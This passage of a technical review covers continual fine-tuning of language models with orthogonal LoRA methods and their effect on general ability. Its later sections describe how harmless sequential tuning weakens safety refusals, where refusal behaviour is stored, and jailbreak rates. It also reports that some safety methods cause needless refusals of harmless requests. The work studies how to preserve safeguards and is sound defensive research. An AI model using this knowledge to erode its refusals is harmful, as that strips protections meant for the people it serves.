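| MMLU | 46.6 | 42.3 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 26.1 | 14.7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.2 | 33.6 | 30.1 | 36.6 |
| TyDiQA | 23.5 | 21.7 | 33.2 | 31.6 |
| BoolQ | 70.6 | 53.4 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| PIQA | 76.2 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 75.3 |
| Average change | | -7.0 | -2.6 | -2.3 |

Full fine-tuning lowered the average score by only 2.6 points, even though the model lost nearly all of its math ability, because its scores on TyDiQA and BoolQ rose. The Chinese and German tasks in TRACE may have helped on TyDiQA. MMLU barely changed, so testing general ability with MMLU alone, as the O-LoRA paper did, would have missed the loss in math ability.

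Wang and colleagues say that full fine-tuning harms general abilities more than LoRA does. By average change, this holds for three of their five models. On GSM8K it holds for all five, where full fine-tuning left scores of 2 to 4% and the reused adapter left 15 to 25%. The largest drop was in Llama-2-13B-Chat, from 43.1% to 2.1%. (The paper's abstract gives its starting score as 28.8%, which doesn't match the detailed results.)

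Replay preserved the trained tasks best, but the GSM8K score still fell to 3.0%. A model can therefore retain every task in the training sequence and still lose an ability outside it.

Part of the math loss probably comes from the training data. TRACE's arithmetic tasks have bare numbers as answers, so training on them may teach the model to skip the working that GSM8K problems need. Llama-2's reasoning scores rose after training on ScienceQA, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write out reasoning for every training example. Models trained on this data scored 12.7 points higher on GSM8K than models trained with full fine-tuning and 13.2 points higher than those trained with replay. However, these models were trained on only 500 examples per task, so some of the benefit could come from training less.

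### Instruction following

The Instruction Following Delta uses the same formula, but with two sets of open-ended prompts instead of the general tests. One set has 175 prompts on tasks such as writing emails and programming, and the other has 300, mostly from community question-and-answer forums. However, Wang and colleagues report how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answer to the original model's, not the average score change defined by the formula.

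| Training method | Tuned model better | Tie | Original model better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 12% | 30% | 58% |
| Replay | 15% | 31% | 55% |
| Training data with written-out reasoning | 20% | 30% | 50% |

In a separate plot, the reused adapter did worse than both full fine-tuning and replay, so Wang and colleagues advise caution about using LoRA for continual learning.

These results show a clear decline, but not whether the models misunderstood the prompts or just gave shorter answers. Most TRACE tasks have short answers, and a model that has learned to answer in a word or a line would probably lose many comparisons on requests for advice or an email.

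The TRACE paper scored O-LoRA only on the trained tasks, so it doesn't measure general knowledge or instruction following for an orthogonal method. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025), the GainLoRA paper, partly fills this gap. It trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the TRACE sequence with several methods and then ran six general tests. Scores often fell, but less with GainLoRA than with O-LoRA or InfLoRA. GainLoRA's gates could explain this, since they can turn an adapter down on unrelated text, while O-LoRA and InfLoRA add every adapter at full strength. But GainLoRA trains its gates to close only on inputs from earlier tasks, so closing on general text would be a side effect.

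### Why the penalty leaves out pretraining

O-LoRA's penalty for task $t$ sums the new adapter's overlap with adapters $1$ to $t-1$. The first task has no earlier adapters, so its adapter trains as ordinary LoRA and can change the model's response to any text. Even for later tasks, the penalty has no term for the pretrained matrix $W$, which holds the model's general knowledge.

Wang and colleagues argue that LoRA is less prone to forgetting pretrained knowledge because it freezes the pretrained weights $W$. But this preserves only the term $Wx$, and every adapter still adds its own output to it.

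Suppose a layer receives $(1,0)$ for a review and $(0,1)$ for a history question. The review adapter has $B_1 = (1,1)$ and $A_1 = (1,0)^\top$. It adds $(1,0)$ to the output for the review, as intended, but also to the output for the history question. The next adapter has $B_2 = (1,-1)$ and $A_2 = (0,1)^\top$. Both factors are orthogonal to those of the first adapter. This adapter adds $(0,-1)$ to the output for the history question, so together the two adapters change that output by $(1,-1)$, even though the orthogonality penalty is zero.

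The penalty may have raised the MMLU score from 28.6 to 33.6 by making the updates smaller, which would change the model's behavior less on all text. Another possibility is that general text shares its main input directions with the trained tasks, so avoiding those directions also partly preserves the model's behavior on general text.

InfLoRA has the same gap because its memory is empty when the first task arrives. It builds $B_1$ from the main directions of that task's inputs, so if general text shares those directions, the first adapter could damage general abilities more than one with random directions. Running a sample of general text through the model before the first task and storing its main directions would help, but general text is so varied that these directions could take up much of the space that later tasks need.

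### Keeping adapters away from the pretrained matrix's main directions

The pretraining data for most models is unavailable, but the pretrained weights are always at hand. *OPLoRA* (2025), by Xiong and Xie, uses them to decide what to protect. It applies a singular value decomposition to each pretrained matrix,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top,$$

where $v_i$ is an input direction, $u_i$ is the output direction that $W$ maps it to, and $\sigma_i$ is how much $W$ stretches it. The method keeps adapters out of the $k$ directions with the largest $\sigma_i$, which it takes to hold the most important pretrained knowledge.

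Let the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ be the leading output and input directions. Removing them from both sides of an adapter gives the update

$$\Delta W = (I - U_kU_k^\top)\,AB\,(I - V_kV_k^\top).$$

Then $\Delta W v_i = 0$ for each protected input direction, so the new matrix still maps $v_i$ to $\sigma_iu_i$. For example, let $W$ have 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let every entry of $AB$ be 1. With $k = 1$, only the bottom-right entry of the update is nonzero, and the new matrix has 10 and 2 on its diagonal. The input $(1,0)$ still gives $(10,0)$, but the output for $(0,1)$ doubles.

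The projection protects $W$'s behavior along the directions it amplifies most, whatever text the model processes. It gives weaker protection to general knowledge that depends on weak directions of $W$, and many layer inputs have a large component there. The guarantee against forgetting in a layer depends on its inputs, which do not necessarily lie mostly in the directions that $W$ amplifies most.

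Xiong and Xie tested versions with $k = 16$ and $k = 128$ against four other LoRA-based methods, including ordinary LoRA. They measured how closely each update aligned with the top $k$ directions of the original matrix, which they call $\rho_k$, and how much the model forgot on three commonsense reasoning tasks it had not trained on. The version with $k = 128$ had the lowest alignment at every $k$ they checked, though the alignment wasn't exactly zero because they computed the directions with a faster, approximate decomposition. Methods with lower $\rho_{16}$ also forgot less.

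That correlation is a reason to take the idea seriously, but it comes from only a few methods, which differ in other ways too. It also seems to conflict with SLoRA's results on TRACE, which were best when the method kept the parts of an update that align most with the pretrained matrix. However, SLoRA's scores are for the trained tasks, while *OPLoRA* looked at tasks outside the training. Updates along the main directions of $W$ may be the best for learning a new task and also the most likely to damage general knowledge.

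Combining *OPLoRA* with O-LoRA would be simple in principle, since the protected directions of $W$ could be treated as an extra earlier adapter. With $k = 128$ and fifteen rank-8 adapters, the combination would use 248 directions, which is 6% of the space in a model of width 4,096 and 24% in one of width 1,024.

### Estimating the gradients of pretraining

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, instead try to reconstruct what the pretraining data would have protected. Their method, EOUPCT, uses the original model to generate text that the new task is likely to damage and then limits training so that the model's behaviour on this text changes little. For each task $t$, it works as follows:

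1. Put a learnable soft prompt $P$ in front of the original model and generate a short sequence $S(P)$.
2. Run this sequence through the original and current models. The loss $L_{pre}$ is the mean squared difference between their internal representations, and its gradient $g_{pre}$ stands in for the unknown pretraining gradient.
3. Take a trial step on the new task and adjust $P$ to make $L_{pre}$ as large as possible after that step. This finds the text that the new task would damage most. A penalty on the squared cosine between $g_{pre}$ and the estimates from earlier tasks keeps the method from generating similar text each time.
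4. Remove the stored gradients of earlier tasks from both $g_{new}$, the new task's gradient, and $g_{pre}$.
5. If $g_{new} \cdot g_{pre} < 0$, a step that helps the new task would increase $L_{pre}$. In that case, subtract from $g_{new}$ its projection onto $g_{pre}$, which leaves $g_{new}^*$.

6. Update the weights against $g_{new}^* + g_{pre}$.

Language models normally generate text by choosing one token at a time, and gradients can't pass through that choice. In step 1, the method therefore uses Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the model's score for each possible next token, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and feeds the weighted average of all token embeddings back into the model.

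For example, if $g_{new} = (3,4)$ and $g_{pre} = (-1,0)$, their dot product is $-3$, and the correction gives $g_{new}^* = (0,4)$. Step 6 then adds $g_{pre}$, so the model is updated in the direction opposite to $(-1,4)$. The added term also moves the model back toward its original behaviour on the generated text, which an orthogonality constraint alone would not do.

At the start of the first task, the current model is the original model, so $L_{pre}$ and its gradient are zero on every text. There is no gradient direction to avoid, so the method offers no protection until training has changed the weights. After that, its main effect is to keep the model close to the original.

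Wang, Li and colleagues also argue that protecting the worst-affected text protects all pretrained knowledge. Their proof assumes that soft prompts can approximate any pretraining text, though a later remark relaxes this to text at risk from the new task. That seems a strong assumption for the short sequences they use. They tried prompts and sequences of 4 to 32 tokens, and results stopped improving before 32.

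### What the estimated gradients add

Wang, Li and colleagues trained six models on fifteen SuperNI tasks in three orders, using rank-4 adapters. They then tested the models on nine MMLU subjects, grouped into STEM, humanities and other. The table gives the points lost on MMLU, averaged over the three groups.

| Model | LoRA | O-LoRA | GainLoRA | EOUPCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
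| Qwen3-4B | 6.3 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemma2-9B | 12.7 | 10.9 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Average | 8.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 |

O-LoRA lost less general knowledge than ordinary LoRA on all six models, but it prevented only about a quarter of the loss. In the 2023 test on LLaMA-7B, it prevented almost three quarters, lowering the Alpaca model's score by 3.9 points, while a reused adapter lowered it by 14.2. The six newer models started with far more general knowledge (Qwen3-8B scored about 74% on the same subjects), so the newer result is probably the better guide. GainLoRA lost as much as O-LoRA on average, so its advantage on general ability after TRACE may not carry over to other models and tasks.

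EOUPCT lost the least general knowledge on every model. Its average score on the trained tasks was also 2.6 to 9.8 points higher than O-LoRA's, so it didn't retain more by learning less. These results cover only multiple-choice knowledge, and TRACE showed that MMLU scores can hold steady while math performance drops sharply.

With Qwen3-4B, the full method lost 0.7 points on the STEM questions. Without the constraint between new-task and estimated pretraining gradients, it lost 3.0, about the same as O-LoRA's 2.9. This suggests that the method does better than O-LoRA on that model because of the constraint. With only the search for vulnerable text removed, it lost 2.0.

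Removing the orthogonality between tasks caused the largest loss, 4.1 points, and was also the most harmful change on Llama3-3B and Gemma2-2B. Keeping new tasks orthogonal to one another therefore seems to protect general knowledge too, even though the constraint does not include it. This is consistent with O-LoRA's gain on MMLU, though smaller updates could again be the reason.

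## Safety behaviour after repeated customization

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with things like weapons, fraud or harassment. Tuning them on new tasks can weaken these refusals even when the training data is harmless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured this by tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three TRACE tasks, in all six possible orders. The tasks were completing Python code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. After each task they gave the model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and a separate model judged the answers. Averaged over the six orders, the share of harmful answers rose by about 17 percentage points on Mistral, to 68.7%, and by about 28 points on Llama, from 5.8%.

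Each task got a new rank-16 adapter, trained on top of the merged earlier ones. This setup is essentially O-LoRA without the orthogonality penalty, so freezing finished adapters isn't enough to preserve a model's refusals.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite work by Qi and colleagues that found this. A model that starts with "I can't help with that" usually goes on to refuse, and a model that starts answering usually carries on. Ordinary task data contains thousands of requests that are all answered directly, so it trains the model to start answering.

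The tuned models also refused fewer harmless requests, which fits this explanation. Llama-3 refused 72.4% of requests that sound dangerous but aren't before tuning, and 12.3% after three tasks. The model had become more willing to answer almost anything, which would be an improvement for some users.

Tuning may also weaken safety by pulling a model back toward how it behaved before safety training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that training examples with large gradients damaged safety most and moved the model toward its pretrained behaviour. Examples with moderate gradients taught the task with little harm to safety.

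The order of training matters too. Safety training normally comes last, and the forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that continual learning takes away this advantage. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite a two-task experiment by Ung and colleagues that supports the point: safety suffered more when task tuning followed safety tuning than when it came before. (People can also weaken refusals on purpose by tuning a model on harmful examples.)

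### What repetition adds

The table gives the share of harmful answers after each step, averaged over the six task orders. Each task comes first, second and third equally often, so differences between the columns don't come from some tasks being more harmful than others.

| Model | Before tuning | After one task | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.7 |
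| Llama-3-8B | 5.8 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |

The first task caused most of the loss in safety, 17 of the 28 points on Llama and 12 of the 17 on Mistral. Later tasks caused smaller losses, and some reversed part of the earlier loss. In one task order on Mistral, the share fell from 72.9% to 57.9% after training on code. No order returned either model to its starting level.

The last task also had a large effect. Llama ended at 47.7% when the last task was science questions, 30.9% when it was summarization and 22.1% when it was code. Harmful requests often read like questions, so a model just trained to answer questions may be more likely to answer them. A model just trained to write code may give poor answers that the judge doesn't count as harmful.

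Repeated tuning can make a model less safe even when the tasks are similar. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tuned Mistral and Llama on three batches of Python code in a row, the share of harmful answers rose by 17.5 percentage points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

### Where the safety training is stored

Whether O-LoRA could prevent this depends on where the model's safety training is stored. That is an inference from how the penalty works, and no published experiment seems to test it directly.

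If a developer does the safety training in an adapter and then customizes the model with O-LoRA, the safety adapter counts as an earlier task. The penalty therefore pushes every later adapter away from the safety adapter's directions. How much this protects the safety behaviour depends on which low-rank factor the penalty constrains.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the model refuses when the first output is above 0.5. The safety adapter has $B_1 = (1,0)$ and $A_1 = (1,0)^\top$. A harmful request with input $(1,1)$ gives a first output of 1, so the model refuses. A task adapter with $B_2 = (0,1)$ and $A_2 = (-0.8, 0)^\top$ has zero input-side overlap with the safety adapter, but adding it lowers the first output to 0.2, so the model complies. An output-side constraint would have forced the task adapter to write to the second output, leaving the refusal intact.

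For refusals, the output-side penalty in the O-LoRA paper could therefore work better than the input-side penalty in the released code. There is some evidence that real refusals work a bit like this example. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report that Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open models and found that a single direction in each model's internal activations controls refusal. But O-LoRA adapts the query and value matrices, whose outputs pass through further steps before they reach those activations, so the protection would be indirect.

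Most chat models have their safety training in the base weights. O-LoRA's penalty covers only earlier adapters, so the method has no way to protect that training or the model's general knowledge.

If the developer has published the weights from before and after instruction tuning, their difference $V$ could serve as an earlier adapter. A method called Safe LoRA uses this difference, but in the opposite way. It keeps updates inside the subspace that $V$ writes to, instead of outside it, by replacing an update $\Delta W$ with

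$$\frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}\,\Delta W$$

whenever the two are too dissimilar. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied this to their finished adapters in three of the orders. On Llama, it cut harmful answers from 38.3% to 20.3%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, it didn't help at the same setting (72.4%, against 69.6% without it). A stricter setting brought Mistral back to about its starting level in the one order they tried.

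The TRACE paper by Wang and colleagues defines Safety Delta, a measure that could test O-LoRA's safety after repeated customization. It applies the before-and-after formula of the General Ability Delta to safety tests. However, Wang and colleagues scored O-LoRA only on the trained tasks.

### SafeAnchor and its O-LoRA baseline

Guo, Wu and Yiu report a safety score for O-LoRA in *SafeAnchor* (preprint, April 2026). They tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code, with 5,000 examples per domain and five random seeds. The safety score averages three percentages: how often the model refuses harmful HarmBench requests, how truthfully it answers TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and how unbiased its answers are on BBQ, a test of social bias. The domain score combines tests of the three subjects.

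| Method | Safety | Domain | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 | 46.1 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 | 44.8 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 | 45.0 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 | 45.2 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 | 45.1 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 | 45.7 |

O-LoRA prevented only 5.1 of the 47.8 points lost with plain LoRA, or about 11%. This is expected from the storage argument, since the safety training of Llama-2-7B-Chat is in its base weights. The small gain could come from O-LoRA's smaller updates. With adversarial suffixes (text optimized to make a model comply) added, the model refused 34.8% of requests after O-LoRA and 31.2% after plain LoRA, a difference within the variation between seeds.

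MMLU scores fell by only about a point with every method, so a model can lose much of its safety training while its general knowledge hardly changes.

SafeGrad, the strongest baseline, removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with a safety gradient. SafeAnchor instead identifies a whole safety subspace and keeps training out of it:

1. Take 500 examples, some of harmful requests with refusals and some of harmless requests with helpful answers. For each one, compute the gradient $g$ of the answer's log-probability with respect to the adapter's parameters.
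2. Average the products $gg^\top$ into a matrix $F$, the empirical Fisher information. Keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues until they account for 90% of the total. These are the columns of $V$.
3. During tuning, replace each task gradient $g_t$ with $g_t - VV^\top g_t$. In layers where safety seems to matter less, add part of the removed component back.
4. Add a loss that penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities on the 500 examples.
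5. After each domain, check the refusal rate on 200 HarmBench prompts. If it has fallen by more than 5%, train for 200 more steps with the safety examples mixed in.
6. Recompute the eigenvectors on the tuned model and combine them with the old ones.

A small step changes the probability of safe answers most along the eigenvectors of $F$ with the largest eigenvalues. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, show that, to second order, an update $\delta$ degrades alignment by $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$. Suppose $F$ has eigenvalues 9, 0.7 and 0.3, and an update moves one unit along each eigenvector. The damage is 5, and removing the part of the update along the first eigenvector cuts it to 0.5.

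In SafeAnchor, about 8 directions were enough to reach 90%, out of the 131,072 parameters in one matrix's adapter, so the projection leaves nearly all the space free for new tasks. The method is a compressed version of Farajtabar and colleagues' orthogonal gradient descent, and its protection is equally local. The algorithm projects the gradient rather than the optimizer's step, so the version of Adam that Guo and colleagues used can bring back some of what the projection removed.

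They added the components one at a time to see what each contributed:

| Version | Safety | Domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Strict projection | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Projection with part of the component added back | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Plus the loss on output probabilities | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Plus monitoring (full SafeAnchor) | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Strict projection alone recovers 36 of the 47.8 points. If this result is right, orthogonality can protect refusals when the protected directions come from safety data, and O-LoRA fails because its directions come from earlier tasks. Adding back part of the removed component loosens the protection and should lower the safety score, but in the table the score rises by 2.8 points. Guo and colleagues don't explain why.

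### Problems with SafeAnchor's numbers

Several of the reported numbers are hard to believe. The starting safety score of 91.4 is an average of three percentages, so even if the model refused every harmful request and showed no bias, it would need 74.2 on TruthfulQA. Meta's 2023 Llama 2 paper reports about 57% for the 7B chat model, counting answers that are both true and informative. With that score, the average couldn't exceed 85.7. Guo and colleagues may have scored TruthfulQA differently, but they don't list the three components.

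The fall in the score also looks too steep. In an appendix, plain LoRA training continues through finance and science, and the safety score drops to 24.9, so its three components add up to only 74.7. Even if the model no longer refused anything, its truthfulness and freedom from bias together would have to have fallen by about 100 points, from at least 174.2. Ordinary tuning on finance and science questions is unlikely to do that. The appendix attributes the slower decline at the end to the refusal rate approaching a floor, which suggests that the scores behave like refusal rates and not like the average the paper defines.

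The same appendix reports identical domain scores after each training stage (medicine, law and code), 61.4 ± 0.5 for SafeAnchor and 62.7 ± 0.6 for plain LoRA. A score that includes tests of law and code should rise as the model trains on them. Perhaps the final score was copied into the earlier columns, in which case the table doesn't show how learning progressed.

The monitoring figures are also inconsistent. In the text, a fall in the refusal rate triggers extra training, but the appendix bases the threshold on the composite score, setting it at 86.8 (95% of 91.4). SafeAnchor's final average of 85.2 is below that threshold. According to the appendix, two of the five seeds needed extra training after the code domain and ended at 89.0. If those were composite scores, the other three seeds would have averaged 82.7 and should have triggered extra training too.

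On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the starting score is 88.7, so the model must have refused at least 66.1% of HarmBench requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that their version of this model gave harmful answers to 52.1% of HarmBench requests, so it refused at most 47.9%. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, different prompts or different judges.

Task order also had a smaller effect in *SafeAnchor* than in the other study. Plain LoRA's final safety score in *SafeAnchor* ranged from 40.5 to 44.9 across six orders, while the share of harmful answers from Llama-3 in the other study ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. This difference could be because the studies used different tasks.

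No independent replication of SafeAnchor seems to have appeared by October 2026. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite it but don't rerun it. The comparison with O-LoRA also covers only one 7B model, since Guo and colleagues left O-LoRA out of their Mistral experiments. Projecting away from safety gradients is a sound idea, and the ranking of the methods may hold, but the sizes of the gains shouldn't be relied on until someone reproduces them.

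### Keeping a few safety examples

SafeAnchor stores 500 safety examples and uses them throughout training, which O-LoRA's setting doesn't allow. This restriction is easier to relax for safety than for other tasks, because old data is often deleted when it belongs to customers, whereas developers can write safety examples or use public ones. It would therefore be useful to know how much the examples achieve without any projection.

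Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested several continual-learning methods this way. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful requests and half harmless requests that look harmful, and then on one further task. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over three test sets, and the model's accuracy on the math task.

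| Method | After math | After sentiment | After code | Math accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain LoRA | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 24.8 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 23.8 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 22.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 20.4 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 22.6 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 22.0 |

Dark Experience Replay and A-GEM, which store a set of safety examples 5% the size of the task data, did best. Dark Experience Replay trains the model to keep giving the outputs it gave on those examples before tuning. A-GEM is a more efficient version of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, and corrects a task gradient only when it would raise the loss on the stored examples. EWC penalizes changes to weights that mattered for safety, and MagMax merges the models after training. Neither stores examples, and both did worse on math and code.

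Safety is the first task in the sequence in this setup, so O-LoRA's penalty would cover it. This remains untested because Alssum and colleagues didn't include O-LoRA. They also tuned on only one task after the safety training, so their results don't show what happens after repeated customization.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested replay over three tasks, mixing 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 examples. They compared two methods: one trains the model on the written refusals and helpful answers, and the other, Dark Experience Replay, trains it to match the original model's outputs. The table shows percentages after the third task, averaged over three task orders.

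| | Mistral, harmful answers | Mistral, harmless requests refused | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Training on written answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Matching original outputs | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Matching the original outputs kept both models close to their original behaviour. Llama still gave few harmful answers but refused many requests needlessly, while Mistral still gave harmful answers to nearly half of the harmful requests. Orthogonal methods have the same limit. Even a perfect one would only preserve the model's original behaviour, so a model that was unsafe to begin with would still need new safety training.

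Training on the written answers nearly eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a company testing only its own tasks wouldn't notice the refusals. Guo and colleagues don't measure needless refusals, so some of SafeAnchor's lead could come with the same problem.

The two studies also report different results for replay. Mixing 10% safety data into the training gave a safety score of only 64.8 in *SafeAnchor*, while a similar share nearly eliminated harmful answers in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study. The choice of data might explain the difference. *SafeAnchor* takes its safety data from BeaverTails, which also contains harmful answers, and doesn't describe how the data was filtered for this baseline.

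The second study also shows that a model can largely keep its refusal direction and still give harmful answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado estimated this direction in Mistral before and after tuning by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. After training on written answers, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the old one, and 1.0% of answers were harmful. After tuning without replay, the similarity was 0.74, but 69.6% of answers were harmful. So an orthogonality constraint that keeps this direction fixed may not be the best way to keep a model safe.

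All of this evidence comes from experiments on open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and none of the experiments used models from a deployed customization service. Alssum and colleagues simulate a company that tunes models on data its customers upload, but they chose the data and trained the models themselves. The results show that harmless tuning can weaken refusals, but they don't show how often this happens to paying customers or whether providers' checks catch it.

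### Safety training that comes last

Orthogonality can also protect a model's abilities from its safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a method for this called OGPSA. It computes gradients on a few small datasets of general abilities, such as reasoning and coding, and makes them orthogonal to one another. It then removes those directions from every safety gradient, recomputing them every few steps. The remaining gradient gives the steepest improvement in safety that leaves the general tasks' losses unchanged to first order. SafeAnchor does the same with the roles reversed, protecting safety while the model trains on other tasks.

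Sun and colleagues applied the method to standard safety training, in which the model learns first from example answers and then from comparisons between better and worse answers. Across ten tests, four of safety and six of general ability, the average gain over the starting model rose from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Because the average combines safety and ability, it doesn't show by itself how much ability the method preserved.

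Safety training with ordinary LoRA may need less protection of this kind. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (October 2025), Mou, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse using only harmful requests paired with safe answers. Full fine-tuning cut successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) on one test from 18.3% to 0.05%, but MMLU fell from 54.5 to 9.3, well below what guessing would score. They found that such models often refused harmless requests. With LoRA, jailbreaks fell to 0.45% and MMLU only to 53.5. LoRA lowered MMLU more on Mistral-7B, from 56.8 to 53.4.

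To explain the difference, they compared the eight main input directions of each update with the eight main input directions of the original weight matrix. The highest cosine between them was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a nearly orthogonal subspace, where it doesn't interfere with the model's other abilities.

Chance partly explains the low number. Two random directions in a space of width 4,096 typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and the largest of 64 such values is about 0.04. Mou and colleagues also report the most similar matrices in each model, which raises the figure expected by chance. LoRA's safety updates therefore don't seem to favor unused directions, although they don't concentrate on the model's main ones as full fine-tuning does. Comparing only eight directions out of thousands also leaves most of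 the matrix unchecked.

Adapters trained on finance and code overlapped more with the model's main directions than the safety adapter did, and they lowered general performance more. This agrees with the OPLoRA results, in which updates that avoided the main directions caused less forgetting.

Mou and colleagues also added safety training in three rounds, each covering new kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreak success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, 5.8% and then 1.5%, while MMLU stayed within a point of its starting value. Repeated customization can therefore make a model safer if each round is safety training.

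These experiments don't train the model on any ordinary task after the safety training. A developer could keep a safety adapter like this one separate, treat it as the first task and then customize the model with O-LoRA. The penalty would then apply to the safety adapter, but that adapter responds to only a few input directions, so later adapters could still respond to the rest of a harmful request. Repeating the safety training after each customization would avoid this problem, but it would require more training and might cause more needless refusals.
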